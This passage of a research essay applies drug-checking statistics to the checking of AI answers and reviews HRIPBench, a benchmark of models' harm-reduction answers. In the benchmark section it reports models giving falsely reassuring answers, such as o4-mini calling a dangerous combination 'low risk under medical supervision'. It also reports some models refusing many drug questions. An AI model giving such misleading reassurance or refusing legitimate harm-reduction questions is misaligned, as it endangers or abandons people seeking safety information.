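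Kusko and Aldy (2026) report in *Cychlorphine* that cychlorphine had turned up in the drug supply of at least ten US states by August 2026. They describe a young woman found unresponsive and barely breathing. She later said she had taken alprazolam, a benzodiazepine, and denied knowingly using an opioid. The hospital's urine screen matched her account: it was positive for benzodiazepines and negative for fentanyl and other opioids. But a specialist laboratory found cychlorphine in her blood.

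In a German case, a man almost died after taking a tablet that an online shop had sold as a sedative. *Mislabeling of an online "alprazolam triazolobenzophenone" pill leads to severe intoxication* (Zschiesche, Nadler and colleagues, 2026) reports that the tablet contained the opioid cychlorphine and no sedative of the labelled kind. The routine opioid screen was negative here too. Doctors kept him alive on a ventilator, but because nobody suspected an opioid, he never received naloxone, the drug that reverses opioid overdoses. Hospital screens use antibodies much as strips do, and a negative result can mislead trained staff as easily as someone testing at home.

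### What the result says about the risk

Sensitivity and specificity describe how a test behaves when the contents of the bag are already known. The person with the strip has the opposite problem, since they know the result and want to know the contents. Bayes' rule connects the two. If a share $\pi$ of bags contain the adulterant and the test has sensitivity $s$ and specificity $c$, the risk that remains after a negative result is

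$$P(\text{adulterated} \mid \text{negative}) = \frac{\pi(1-s)}{\pi(1-s) + (1-\pi)\,c}$$

Suppose 5% of bags of substance X contain a dangerous adulterant, and a test strip for it has a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 90%. Of 20,000 bags, 1,000 are adulterated, and the strip flags 950 of them and misses 50. It also wrongly flags 1,900 of the 19,000 clean bags. A positive result is therefore right 950 times out of 2,850, or one time in three. Of the 17,150 negative results, 50 are wrong, so a bag that tests negative has about a 0.3% chance of containing the adulterant.

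That calculation assumes that the adulterant is in the part of the bag the person tests. Drug users compare uneven mixing to a chocolate chip cookie, because one bite may contain several chips and the next none. Suppose the adulterant is in the tested portion only half the time. Among the 1,000 adulterated bags, 500 tested portions contain it, and the strip misses 25 of those. The other 500 portions are clean, and the strip wrongly flags 50 of them, leaving 450 negative results for dangerous bags. In total, 475 adulterated bags now test negative.

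A strip that cannot detect the adulterant at all does even worse, flagging 10% of bags whether or not they are adulterated.

| Situation | Adulterated bags testing negative | Clean bags testing negative | Risk after a negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adulterant evenly mixed | 50 | 17,100 | 0.3% |
| Adulterant in the tested portion half the time | 475 | 17,100 | 2.7% |
| Adulterant the strip cannot detect | 900 | 17,100 | 5.0% |

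All three users see the same two lines. Someone who assumes the first situation when the third applies believes the risk has fallen to 0.3%, when it is still 5%, about 17 times as high. This false reassurance can leave people worse off than no test if it leads them to take more or drop other precautions. Piercey and colleagues report that many consider dissolving the whole sample before dipping the strip to be the ideal method. This deals with uneven mixing, but it doesn't help if the strip can't detect the drug.

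Real figures can be much higher than the invented 0.3%. In the Los Angeles study, 19% of the samples containing fentanyl also contained xylazine. After a negative strip, the figure was still 11%. Benzodiazepines are more common in some places. Substance Drug Checking's *2025 Annual Report*, from a service in British Columbia, records them in 41.5% of 2,407 opioid samples. If a strip had the 67% sensitivity and 82% specificity that one Canadian study measured for benzodiazepine strips, a negative result in that market would leave a risk of about 22% that the sample contained benzodiazepines.

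Patterson, Young and Vaccarino (2016) warned in *Novel psychoactive substances* that drug checking results could "incorrectly suggest safety" and that checking loses much of its value unless someone explains its limits. Marland and colleagues fear a "false sense of safety", especially among people who take several doses. NUAA tells people who hand out strips never to present a negative result as a green light.

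### When two tests share a weakness

One response to an imperfect test is to add another. How much this helps depends on why each test fails.

In the unevenly mixed bag described earlier, one strip misses the adulterant 47.5% of the time. If the person dips a second strip in the same water, and the strips' own errors are independent, both will miss it about 41% of the time. The second strip adds little because most misses happen when the pinch of powder contains no adulterant, and both strips are testing the same pinch. If the person instead tests a fresh pinch from elsewhere in the bag, and its contents are unrelated to the first pinch's, both strips will miss the adulterant only about 23% of the time.

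Combining different kinds of test can detect more than using one kind alone. In one Canadian study, strips detected 67% of the samples containing benzodiazepines and infrared spectroscopy detected 26%, but together they detected 75%, close to the 76% expected if their misses were independent. In another, strips detected 62.5%, infrared 8.3% and the combination 70.8%, exactly the sum of the two, because infrared found only samples that the strips missed. That study was small, but the tests plausibly miss different samples because a strip can miss a drug whose molecule has the wrong shape for its antibodies, while infrared mainly misses drugs present in small amounts.

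More generally, the chance that two checks both miss an error is the chance that the first misses it, multiplied by the chance that the second misses it *given that the first did*:

$$P(\text{both miss}) = P(\text{first misses}) \times P(\text{second misses} \mid \text{first misses})$$

Suppose two checks each miss 20% of errors. If their failures are independent, together they miss $0.2 \times 0.2 = 4\%$ of errors. If the second check misses 60% of the errors that the first missed, together they miss $0.2 \times 0.6 = 12\%$, three times as many. The second check's overall miss rate is 20% in both cases, so it can't be used to tell them apart. In the second case, out of 1,000 errors, the second check could miss 120 of the 200 that the first missed and 80 of the 800 that the first caught, for a total of 200.

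### Checks on an AI answer

A person who doubts an AI system's answer can ask again, ask a different model, open a cited source, run the code or consult someone. Some of these checks take more effort than others, but it matters more whether a check adds evidence that the first answer lacked.

Asking the same model again can help reveal guessing, because models usually generate text with some randomness and guesses tend to vary. Kalai and colleagues' answer-twice safeguard relies on this, but it can't catch a mistake the model makes every time.

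Asking a model the same question again is much like dipping more test strips into the same water. Suppose a model has given 100 wrong answers, of which 60 were guesses and 40 were false beliefs picked up in training. When asked again, it repeats a guess 10% of the time and a false belief 95% of the time. The second answer then matches the first in $6 + 38 = 44$ cases, all of them wrong. Asking five times after the first answer, and requiring every answer to match, removes nearly all the guesses but leaves about 31 of the false beliefs. In those cases the person has six matching wrong answers and may be more confident than before.

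How the person asks also matters. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* found that models tend to be more confident in an answer when the prompt presents it as their own. Asking "Are you sure?" leaves the original answer in the conversation, so a new conversation that doesn't mention it is a fairer test.

A second model from another company may make different errors, so it can catch some that asking the first model again would miss. But companies train their models on much of the same public text, and two systems that search the web may find the same mistaken page. The second model's overall accuracy is therefore not enough to show how well it works as a check. A better measure is how often it gives the same wrong answer as the first model, counted over questions with known answers that the first model got wrong. If the two models give different wrong answers, the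 user can at least see that they disagree.

Interpreting agreement or disagreement between models also requires Bayes' rule. Suppose a model is wrong 5% of the time, and a second model flags 80% of its wrong answers and 10% of its right ones. Only about 30% of the flagged answers are actually wrong, so a user who checks them will mostly find correct answers and may stop checking. When the second model agrees, the chance that the answer is wrong is 1.2%. If the models share errors, so that the second flags only 40% of the wrong answers, that chance rises to 3.4%, but the user can't tell from the agreement alone which figure applies.

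A reader who opens a cited source sees text that the model did not write, and can check whether the source exists, supports the claim and concerns the same situation. The citation alone shows none of this. Like the expected colour in a reagent test, it is consistent with either a good answer or a bad one, and *Signals, Evidence, and Context* showed that it can raise trust in both. Even a careful reader of the source will not learn from it that it is wrong, or that the model passed over a better source that disagrees.

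Running code is a stronger check on some points, because the computer follows the instructions as written, whatever the model meant. A crash or an absurd total is strong evidence of a mistake. But a successful run covers only the inputs someone tried, and it cannot show that the model understood the request. Suppose a user in the United States asks for a program that sorts invoices by date, and the model reads 03/04 as 3 April instead of 4 March. If the model also writes the tests, they may repeat the misreading, and the program will pass. A test the user writes from a real invoice whose date they remember would expose the mistake.

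Consulting a person can be the best of these checks or nearly the worst, depending on what the person knows besides the AI system's answer. Someone who only reads the answer is in the same position as the readers in Steyvers and colleagues' experiments, who could barely tell right answers from wrong ones. A specialist can compare the answer with other knowledge, and someone who can examine the object in question has evidence that rereading the answer can't provide. The user should also find out where the person's opinion comes from, because a colleague who asked the same AI system the same question is not a separate source.

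### Naming a test and what it would miss

Drug-checking organisations have had to explain these limits to people who may be about to rely on a result. Some warnings are very general, such as the one on BTNX's product page, *Rapid Response Nitazene Test Strips (Liquid/Powder)*, that the test "does not evaluate drug safety or purity". This is true and worth printing, but it would be equally true of every strip on the market, and it doesn't tell buyers that the test fails to detect some nitazenes.

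Toward the Heart's *Unregulated Drug Supply Substance Information Sheet* (2026), a British Columbia notice about cychlorphine, is more specific. It explains that no test strip detects the drug, that infrared spectroscopy at a drug-checking service can identify it but may miss a small amount, and that a standard urine screen does not detect it. Readers can tell from this that a negative fentanyl strip has no bearing on cychlorphine, and that infrared is a better test for it than a strip, though a negative result would still leave some doubt.

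Of the practices in drug checking, this one seems the strongest candidate for AI systems. Many AI products carry a general notice that the system can make mistakes, which resembles the BTNX warning. In two sentences, the system could instead suggest one check that suits the claim and that the user can run outside the system, and state what that check would not detect. After writing the invoice program, for instance, the system could suggest running it on three invoices whose order the user knows, including one dated 03/04, and add that this would not reveal problems with invoices in another currency.

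The case for applying the practice to AI rests on the logic of testing, which isn't specific to drugs. A check, whether a test strip or a search, reduces the risk only from errors it can detect, and people can't allow for a gap they don't know about. But there is little evidence that the wording works, even for drugs. Marland and colleagues and UNODC both call for clear communication of the strips' limits, without testing whether any particular wording prevents false reassurance. The claim that such wording would prevent false reassurance from AI answers is an inference.

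However, a model that has misunderstood the question may recommend a check based on the same misunderstanding, as it did when it wrote its own tests for the dates. It might also invent a plausible limitation. Even an accurate list of blind spots can be falsely reassuring if readers assume it is complete. Someone writing instructions for a nitazene strip before the first orphine appeared could not have named the orphines, but could have written that the strip detects only some nitazenes, which would have stayed true as new drug families appeared. A statement of what a check covers may stay accurate longer than a list of what it misses, and a good answer would include both.

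Developers could reduce these risks by writing the recommendations in advance for common kinds of claim and having specialists review them, so that the model only has to select from them. They could then test the wording by showing people answers with planted errors, only some of which the recommended check can reveal. If the wording works, people whose answer passes the check should become more confident that it is free of the errors the check covers, while staying cautious about other errors. Wording that makes them less cautious about all errors has failed, even if more people did the check.

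### A hole in the right place

For the wall anchor, an AI system could recommend checking for cables and pipes, then drilling a narrow hole where the anchor will go. Pale powder and then a sudden loss of resistance would suggest plasterboard with a cavity behind it, while red dust and steady resistance would suggest brick. The system should add that the test hole doesn't show whether the load figure is right for this anchor.

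The position of the trial hole matters because walls, like powders, can be uneven. Many plasterboard walls have upright timbers behind the board every half metre or so. If the shelf-builder drills the trial hole a hand's width from where the anchor will go, the drill may hit solid wood while the anchor goes into hollow board. The trial hole, though drilled correctly, would then not show what is behind the board at the anchor's position.

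Asking a second AI system is unlikely to help at this stage. It has no more information about the wall than the first, and the two may agree on a figure simply because both assume standard plasterboard. It would be better to combine the trial hole with the manufacturer's data sheet, because they fail for different reasons. The sheet shows whether the system gave the right figure for this anchor, and for what thickness of board, but only the hole shows what the wall is made of. Both could miss damp that has weakened the board, so if the shelf will hang over a cot, the builder should also use a moisture meter or ask someone to examine the wall in person.

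## Whether people check, and what they do with the result

An accurate drug test doesn't help someone who never uses it, or who gets a bad result and takes the drug as planned. The same is true of the links beneath an AI answer. Researchers have studied how often drug users test their drugs and what they do next, but many of the studies record only what people intended to do.

### Willingness and actual testing

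Day, Criss and colleagues (2018), in *Music festival attendees’ illicit drug use, knowledge and practices*, surveyed 642 people aged 18 to 30 at an Australian festival. Of those who used illegal drugs, 87% said they would be somewhat or highly likely to use a free drug-checking service. Only 5.7% had ever used a testing kit themselves. Most had asked friends what was in their drugs, and more than a third had asked dealers.

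Using a free service takes less effort than buying a kit, so the 87% may have been sincere. Among people who had never tried to find out what their drugs contained and gave a reason, 43% had little access to drug checking or knew little about it, and a free service might reach them. Another 30% were not concerned and presumably would not use it.

Staff at Insite, a supervised injection site in Vancouver, made testing easy by asking clients, as they came in to inject, whether they wanted to check their drugs with a fentanyl test strip. *Evaluation of a fentanyl drug checking service* (Karamouzian, Dohoo and colleagues, 2018) reports 1,411 checks in 134,176 visits over nearly a year, or about 1%. Stated willingness had been much higher elsewhere. In a Canadian survey cited in that paper, 43% said they would frequently check their drugs at such a site. In *High willingness to use rapid fentanyl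 test strips among young adults*, a study of 93 people in Rhode Island, more than 90% said they were willing to use the strips.

The 1% is a share of visits, not people. A client who came every day and tested once a month would have tested on about 3% of visits, and because the records are anonymous, we can't distinguish a few regular testers from many occasional ones. Most of the checks (58%) came after the person had taken the drug. A result that late can't change the dose already injected, but it may explain an overdose or affect what someone does with the rest of the bag.

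Testing was far more common among the 227 people whom Piercey and colleagues surveyed at a Colorado music festival in 2023. Of these, 75.3% had used reagent tests or had someone else test for them, and 66.5% had done the same with fentanyl strips. Just over half (54.4%) said they made sure "always" or "most of the time" that a drug was reagent-tested before they took it. Some of these tests were hardly independent, since 22.9% of the sample had relied on a dealer to do one. The researchers approached people informally at the campsite and didn't record how many declined, so the sample may overrepresent people who care about testing.

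The two groups also had different reasons to test. The festival-goers mostly tested MDMA, cocaine and ketamine, and few of them wanted fentanyl. At Insite, about 80% of the checks were positive for fentanyl. Karamouzian and colleagues suggest that many clients probably expected it and saw little point in confirming it.

### After an unexpected result

Of 74 people who answered the question in a Colorado survey, 39.2% had at some time taken a drug even though it had tested differently than expected. Fentanyl seems to have worried people more, as only 4 of 33 had taken a drug after a positive fentanyl strip. The survey had no question about whether people took less than planned or kept someone with them, so some who took the drug may still have acted on the result.

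Insite's clients who got a positive result more often planned to take less of the drug than to throw it away. Among those who tested before injecting, 36% planned to take less after a positive result, compared with 6% after a negative one. After a positive result, 11% planned to throw the drug away, which was not clearly different from the 7% after a negative one. The study did not record how much people then injected.

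Clients who planned to take less had lower odds of overdose, but this does not show that the plan protected them. Nearly all the recorded overdoses (113 of 120) occurred among people who tested after taking the drug, and some may have tested because they had overdosed.

Research on what people did after checking their drugs is less common than research on what they intended to do. Tobias and colleagues cite a 2022 review of 90 publications on drug checking, of which 22 covered intended changes in behaviour and 16 covered actual changes. In their own survey in British Columbia, 24.1% of people whose sample contained an unexpected active drug reported taking at least one precaution, compared with 13.5% of other respondents. The most common precaution was disposing of the drug.

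The French ChecKnow study separated results by how far they differed from what people expected. Tobias, Del Amo and colleagues (2026), in *Discordant Drug Checking Results and Risk Reduction Behaviours*, analysed answers from 181 people who had visited a drug-checking service in person within the previous six months. Overall, 39 (21.5%) reported a change that reduced their risk.

| What the analysis found | People | Reported a risk-reducing change |
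|---|---|---|
| The expected drug | 126 | 14 (11%) |
| The expected drug and an inactive cutting agent | 15 | 5 (33%) |
| The expected drug and another active drug | 19 | 9 (47%) |
| Not the expected drug | 21 | 11 (52%) |

Sixteen people did not take the drug, sixteen took less than planned and seven changed supplier. Four took more than planned, and another twelve said the analysis had reassured them. After the researchers adjusted for differences between the groups, people whose sample lacked the expected drug were about 5.5 times as likely to report a risk-reducing change as people who got what they expected. The difference for the inactive cutting agent could be due to chance.

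The pattern makes sense, but it depends on people's memories. Respondents reported the result and their response in the same survey, and someone who remembers throwing a drug away may also remember the result as more alarming than it was. Respondents may also have wanted to seem careful. About a third had gone to the service mainly to analyse something they had already taken, but excluding them did not change the pattern.

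It is harder to show that testing prevents overdoses. Marshall, Yi and colleagues, in *A fentanyl overdose prevention intervention involving distribution of fentanyl test strips*, report a randomised trial with 487 participants. One group received strips, practice in using them and counselling on behaviour change. The other received standard education on overdose prevention and naloxone use. During follow-up, 19.8% of the strip group and 14.7% of the comparison group had at least one non-fatal overdose. That difference could be due to chance, and the results are compatible with anything from a fifth fewer overdoses to about twice as many.

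The trial compared two programmes, so it doesn't show what happened to the people who used their strips regularly. According to its protocol, *A randomized clinical trial of a theory-based fentanyl overdose education*, participants took strips home, where they might have had nobody to discuss a result with. Columbia University's *Fentanyl Test Strip Users Report More Overdose Risk Reduction Behaviors* (2025) describes a more encouraging observational study, in which regular strip users in three US states were more likely to take other precautions too. Testing may have led them to do so, but cautious people may also be more likely both to test and to take other precautions.

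### When people can act on a result

For *How do we understand the value of drug checking* (2024), Moran, Ondocsin and colleagues interviewed 13 people who used drugs in San Francisco and 11 service providers and researchers. One man saw no point in testing a drug he had already paid for, because the sellers were "not going to take it back". A woman said she probably wouldn't test if she was in withdrawal and had only a little left. Another man found the test useful because he could still decide not to buy. He tested some heroin before paying for it, found fentanyl and didn't buy it.

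A bad result can also change how someone takes a drug, even if they feel unable to go without it. One clinician described a patient who used a drug after a positive fentanyl test because it was all they had, but kept naloxone within reach.

In Colorado, about a quarter of those who described any obstacles mentioned difficulty getting tests, the most common problem. Fewer mentioned cost or time, and 10% of those who commented on strips found the results hard to interpret. Other people could also be an obstacle. One woman, whose partner trusted strangers' drugs more than she did, said "sometimes it's easier to just go along with it", though she still waited for a test before taking anything herself.

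*A Realist Review of How Community-Based Drug Checking Services Could Be Designed* (Masterton, Falzon and colleagues, 2022) draws on 133 sources to explain why people use these services or stay away. Waiting for results deters people, especially those who use drugs daily, and so does fear of arrest. People are more likely to use a service if they already trust the staff. The review recommends discussing each result as part of a broader conversation about reducing harm, partly so that people understand the test's limits. People interviewed for *‘It'd Be Nice to Know if You're About to Have Drain Cleaner’*, a study to help design a service in Queensland, also wanted advice along with their results. Much of this evidence is about what people say they want or would do, and Masterton and colleagues caution that people who say they are willing to use a service may not use it.

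These studies suggest that people are more likely to check when the tool is at hand, the check costs little, someone can explain the result, and the result can still change what they do. Insite's clients had the tool and staff to explain the result, but they rarely tested, so being able to act on the result may matter most. A client who already assumes that the bag contains fentanyl, and has no other bag, learns little from a positive strip.

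### The links beneath an AI answer

AI systems often link to their sources, so users can readily check what they are told. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, 2026) analysed the web browsing of 900 US adults in March 2025. About 18% of their Google searches produced an AI Overview, a generated summary at the top of the results. People clicked on a source cited in the summary in about 1% of visits to those pages.

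They also clicked on ordinary search results less often when a summary was present (8% of visits, compared with 15% without one) and ended the browsing session more often (26% compared with 16%). These differences remained after the researchers accounted for query length, query type and individual habits, but the study was not an experiment, so it can't establish that the summaries caused them. It also counted clicks only on the first three cited sources.

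Some of the 99% of readers who didn't click may have had little reason to, such as those who wanted to know how many ounces are in a pound. A better test is to ask people to judge whether an answer is right and see whether they check its sources. Ouyang and Narechania (2026), in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, gave 12 undergraduates this task with nine AI systems, without mentioning the references. ChatGPT's references received the most attention, with a click rate of about 12% and a hover rate of about 22%. The students' satisfaction ratings were mostly above 4 out of 5. The study was small, but Kim's larger experiment also found that people seldom opened sources.

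Checking every source would take a long time. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) collected AI Overviews for 3,481 medical questions. The summaries averaged 283 words. Those with sources cited an average of 8.5, and another 327 cited none. At two minutes per source, a reader would need 17 minutes to check the average answer with sources, which takes little more than a minute to read. A reader worried about one claim may need only one of the eight or nine links, but would first have to work out which one.

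Sources can still help people judge when to rely on an AI's answer. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), 308 people answered difficult factual questions with the help of prepared AI answers. Sources made them rely more on correct answers and less on incorrect ones, while explanations made them rely more on both. When an explanation contained inconsistencies, people relied less on incorrect answers, perhaps because a visible contradiction, like an unexpected drug-checking result, gave them a specific reason to stop.

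### The decline of medical disclaimers

AI developers have also relied on disclaimers, which warn users but give them no way to check an answer. In *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025) put 500 medical questions, three times each, to models released between 2022 and 2025. They counted as a disclaimer any statement that the model was not a medical professional or was not qualified to give medical advice. The share of answers with a disclaimer fell from 26.3% for the 2022 model to 12.4% for 2023 models, 7.5% for 2024 and 0.97% for 2025.

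The starting figure is less well supported than the later ones because it comes from a single model, GPT-3.5 Turbo. The count also excludes advice to see a doctor, which may be more useful to a patient than a statement that the model isn't a doctor. Sharma and colleagues queried the models through developer interfaces, so their results would not include any standing notice on a chatbot's website.

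They also report that the disclaimer rate for questions about medical images fell from 19.6% to 1.05%. The 1.05% figure is hard to reconcile with their results for individual models. Gemini 2.0 Flash, one of the four 2025 models, gave disclaimers for 26% to 69% of images, depending on the image type, which alone would put a simple average of the four well above 1.05%.

Disclaimers did not consistently appear where a mistake would be most dangerous. They were more common for images showing serious conditions than for low-risk ones. But across all years, 12.6% of text answers about mental health had a disclaimer, compared with 4.8% of those about emergencies and 2.5% of those about the safety and interactions of medicines. The gap was wider for the 2022 model, at 80.7% for mental health and 0.3% for medicines.

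Sharma and colleagues think the decline endangers patients and want disclaimers in every medical answer. They measured how often disclaimers appeared, but not whether readers acted on them. If readers mostly ignored the disclaimers, removing them did little direct harm and restoring them wouldn't help much.

### Warnings, highlights and making people think

The limited evidence on general warnings is discouraging. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) cites a randomised trial titled *"ChatGPT can make mistakes" warnings fail*. It also describes research in which a warning about AI as a source lowered people's general trust in AI but did not stop false AI claims from influencing their reasoning. People can evidently accept that a system makes mistakes without doubting the particular answer they are reading.

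*SpanUQ* (2026), which presents a method for estimating uncertainty passage by passage, argues that highlighting doubtful passages lets readers check particular claims instead of rechecking or discarding the whole answer. It also warns that readers may assume somebody has checked the unhighlighted passages. This assumption would be most harmful when the model repeats a false claim every time, because comparing its answers cannot expose the error.

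The experiment in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* gives some support to this worry. One kind of mark reduced checking, and the marks on individual words did not make people better at detecting errors. Highlights can apparently prompt people to check, but people can also rely on them instead of checking.

Designers can also make users think before they proceed, using what researchers call cognitive forcing functions. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) tested several with 214 people who reviewed an AI system's plan for a piece of writing. A version focused on the plan's assumptions reduced overreliance the most, without increasing mental effort, but participants thought a version built around "what if" questions was more helpful. Developers who choose an interface by asking users which they prefer could therefore pick a less effective one.

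*Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) describes a theory that people weigh the effort of checking an AI suggestion against the benefit. It cites research in which easily digested explanations reduced overreliance. This seems to conflict with the 308-person experiment, in which explanations increased reliance on wrong answers. A likely reason is that the effect depends on the kind of explanation. Showing a calculation step by step can make an error easier to find, while arguing fluently for a conclusion mainly makes the conclusion more convincing.

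### "Check important information" and a named check

The same weighing of costs and benefits helps to compare a general notice with a named check, meaning one specific test that the user can do. Let $p$ be the chance that an answer is wrong, $d$ the chance that the check would detect the error and $a$ the chance that the user could still act on the result. If acting would avoid harm $H$ and the check costs $c$, it is worth doing when

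$$p \times d \times a \times H > c$$

Suppose the AI system's load figure for the wall anchor has a 10% chance of being wrong, and the manufacturer's data sheet would reveal 80% of such errors. Finding the sheet takes five minutes, and repairing a fallen shelf would take 300. If the shelf-builder hasn't yet bought the anchors, so that $a = 1$, the check saves an average of $0.1 \times 0.8 \times 300 = 24$ minutes, well over the five it takes. If the shelf is already up and there is only a 10% chance that the builder would be willing to take it down, the expected saving falls to 2.4 minutes, less than the check takes. The builder's position is then much like that of the man in San Francisco who couldn't return his drugs.

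A notice that says "check important information" changes little in this calculation. It may raise the reader's estimate of $p$, but by the same amount for every answer, and the reader still has to find a check and work out what it would detect. Naming a check can reduce $c$ by saving the reader the search, and can increase $a$ if it comes before the reader has committed to anything. For the shelf, the system could write, "Before buying, compare my figure with the maker's load table for your board thickness. If the table's figure is lower, use that." The second sentence tells the reader how to use the result, which is part of what a person explaining results at a drug-checking service does.

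Nobody appears to have tested a general notice directly against a named check. The case for the named check rests on the reasons drug users give for not testing, the weak results for general warnings, and the cost-benefit account of overreliance. The strip trial is a reason for caution, because the programme did not reduce overdoses even though participants had a named, cheap check as well as training and counselling. A prompt to check an AI system's answer could likewise increase checking without reducing the harm from wrong answers.

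A useful experiment would therefore record whether people open the source or run the test, and whether they then correct wrong answers and keep right ones. The gap between stated willingness to check and the 1% at Insite suggests that asking people whether they would check is not enough. The experiment would also have to last long enough for the prompt to become familiar.

### Stakes and warning fatigue

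Drug users risk physical harm, but most AI answers matter much less, and people would soon ignore a system that kept asking them to check recipes and film titles. This is a largely valid objection to frequent prompting. When $H$ is small, even a quick check may not be worth the effort, and many of the readers who never opened a source beneath an AI Overview were probably right not to bother.

High stakes alone don't make people check. Insite's clients were injecting drugs that could kill them. Injecting there was safer than in an alley, since staff had treated more than 6,000 overdoses at the site without a death. Even so, 11% of recorded positive checks were associated with an overdose, and some clients needed naloxone. People with a great deal at stake may still skip a check if it tells them nothing new or they have no alternative.

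Repetition is a serious problem for AI prompts. *The Transparency Trap* (2026), an exploratory study of disclaimers, notes that the same standard wording often appears on many types of AI answers. In Anthropic's test of permission requests, people blocked fewer dangerous commands as the session went on, which shows how attention can decline. Approving a command differs from checking an answer, but in both cases people learn from many harmless examples that nothing happens when they click past the request. Sharma and colleagues recommend a disclaimer on every medical answer, which could teach the same lesson. Their other recommendation, to adapt the disclaimer to the seriousness of the case, seems more promising.

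An AI system that suggests checks less often can make better use of people's limited patience. Suppose someone asks 100 questions, five of the answers contain errors that matter, and the person will do only two checks. If they choose answers at random, and a check reveals any error present, they will find 0.1 errors on average. If the system instead suggests checking only ten answers, three of which contain errors that matter, two checks among those ten will find 0.6 errors on average, six times as many for the same number of checks.

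This depends on the system choosing the right ten. Models often cannot identify their wrong answers, but they may be better at identifying serious questions, such as those about a child's medicine or an irreversible payment.

In the example, two errors remain among the 90 answers without a prompt, and readers may assume those answers are safe because they have no prompt. A small permanent notice could help, even if it rarely makes anyone check. It should say that the system suggests checks only for some answers and that nobody has verified the others.

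## When AI systems answer drug users' questions

People who use drugs also ask AI systems questions, and then nobody vouches for either the product or the answer. Wang and colleagues suggest that language models might still be useful because forum volunteers are not always there when someone needs a quick reply, and a static web page can't respond to the details of a person's situation. The team built HRIPBench, a set of 2,160 questions, to measure how often models answer correctly.

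### How HRIPBench works

| Task | Questions | Required answer |
|---|---|---|
| Safety boundaries | 1,638 | Yes or no, with a reason |
| Quantities | 372 | A number with its unit, with a reason |
| Combinations | 150 | One of six risk levels, with a reason |

A question about a safety boundary might be whether it is safe to drive after taking a certain drug. Of the questions about quantities, 123 concern doses, 176 concern timing, such as how quickly nicotine reaches a smoker's brain, and 73 concern purity.

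The reference answers come from four sources: DrugScience, an independent scientific body; Talk to Frank, the British government's drug information service; Drugs and Me, an organisation of health professionals and researchers; and TripSit. Wang and colleagues left out Erowid because it contains a lot of old material, and Bluelight because it is hard to extract consistent data from forum threads. The benchmark therefore compares models' answers with edited guidance rather than trip reports.

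GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model, drafted the questions and answers for the first two tasks from passages in these sources and was told to skip anything ambiguous. A script built the third task from TripSit's combination chart. Real questions are often ambiguous, so the benchmark's questions are probably easier to answer in that respect.

Eleven models answered the questions twice, first unaided and then with up to three passages that a search program had retrieved from the same four sources that supplied the answer key. A high score in the second round shows that a model can use the right passage, but not that the passage is correct. If TripSit's chart has the wrong risk level for a combination, a model that repeats the error still gets credit.

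### Yes-or-no answers

Without retrieval, OpenAI's o4-mini did best on safety boundaries, at 88.8%, and OpenBio-70B, a model specialised in medicine, did worst, at 59.0%. Retrieval improved the accuracy of nine of the eleven models. The best of these nine, DeepSeek-R1-70B, reached 95.3%.

Those percentages leave out the questions a model failed to answer. With retrieval, Qwen-3-32B's accuracy rose from 81.7% to 87.4%, but the share of questions it answered fell from 96.3% to 49.4%. The share of all questions it answered correctly therefore fell from about 79% to about 43%. Wang and colleagues suggest that such drops may occur because drug-related text triggers a model's safety mechanisms or because the extra material makes the instructions harder to follow.

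The published figures imply that o4-mini made about 183 mistakes on these questions, and that in about 147 of them it answered no where the sources said yes. When the question is whether something is safe, a wrong no is cautious. It may make the user trust the next warning less, but it does not lead them into danger. However, 221 of the questions concern requirements, and a wrong no is dangerous when someone asks whether a precaution is necessary.

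### Quantities and combinations

The models were much worse at quantities. Wang and colleagues scored each answer at four levels of tolerance, from an exact match to within 50% of the reference figure, and accuracy was often below 60% at every level. Retrieval helped, but not enough for the team to consider the answers adequate. Gemma-3-27B mostly returned nothing, and gave usable answers to 33.3% of these questions without retrieval and 6.2% with it.

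One of the team's examples, with the drug and amounts changed here, shows how hard it is to score such answers. The source gives the amount of substance X needed for an intense effect as more than 30 units, and the model answers 40. Wang and colleagues treat the extra 10 units as a serious safety risk, because the effect grows with the amount and people vary. Yet 40 is more than 30, so the answer doesn't contradict the source. The problem begins with the source, which gives a minimum but no maximum, much like the heavy band in a dose table. The scoring also treats an answer that is a third too high the same as one that is a third too low, although the high answer is more dangerous with most drugs.

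For drug combinations, Wang and colleagues did distinguish underestimates of risk from overestimates. They counted a model's answer as an underestimate if it rated a combination safer than TripSit did, and as a severe underestimate if the gap was two or more levels. Without retrieval, most models tended to overestimate risks, but some made severe underestimates. Retrieval eliminated the severe underestimates but increased the number of one-level underestimates.

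An error of one level counts as mild, but it could be fatal. The team's example is labelling a "Dangerous" combination "Use with Caution". "Dangerous" combinations can kill, while the benchmark describes those marked "Caution" as not usually physically harmful. Without knowing which levels the models confused, one can't tell whether retrieval made the answers safer overall.

All eleven models date from 2025 or earlier, so these scores don't describe newer models, which may do much better. Size did not reliably predict accuracy among the eleven. The 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen 3 was more accurate on safety boundaries than the 32-billion-parameter version.

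### "Under medical supervision"

Wang and colleagues found that models sometimes turned a safety warning into reassurance by adding a responsible-sounding condition such as "under medical supervision". TripSit rated one combination "Dangerous" because a person who passes out may choke on their own vomit, but o4-mini answered that it presented low risk under careful medical supervision.

An AI system's answer can be true but mislead the person asking. Suppose that taking substances X and Y together seriously harms 1 in 1,000 patients when a nurse monitors their breathing, and 50 in 1,000 people who take them at home. "Low risk under medical supervision" is accurate for the patients, but the person asking is at home, where the risk is 50 times as high, and should be told that the combination is dangerous.

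The error in this phrase is easy to miss because the phrase resembles a safety warning. It works as one for someone who can get supervision and decides to wait for it. Many people who use illegal drugs can't get supervision, and a reader in a hurry may remember only "low risk". An AI system could avoid this by answering for the person's actual situation and putting the condition first: "Not at home. Hospitals combine these only while someone watches the patient's breathing." The same applies when a reader with a hollow wall is told that a wall anchor will hold a shelf "when fixed into solid brick".

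HRIPBench consists of single questions with no conversation history, whereas real users come back, add details and argue. The best-known case of harm involved many months of conversation.

### The death of Sam Nelson

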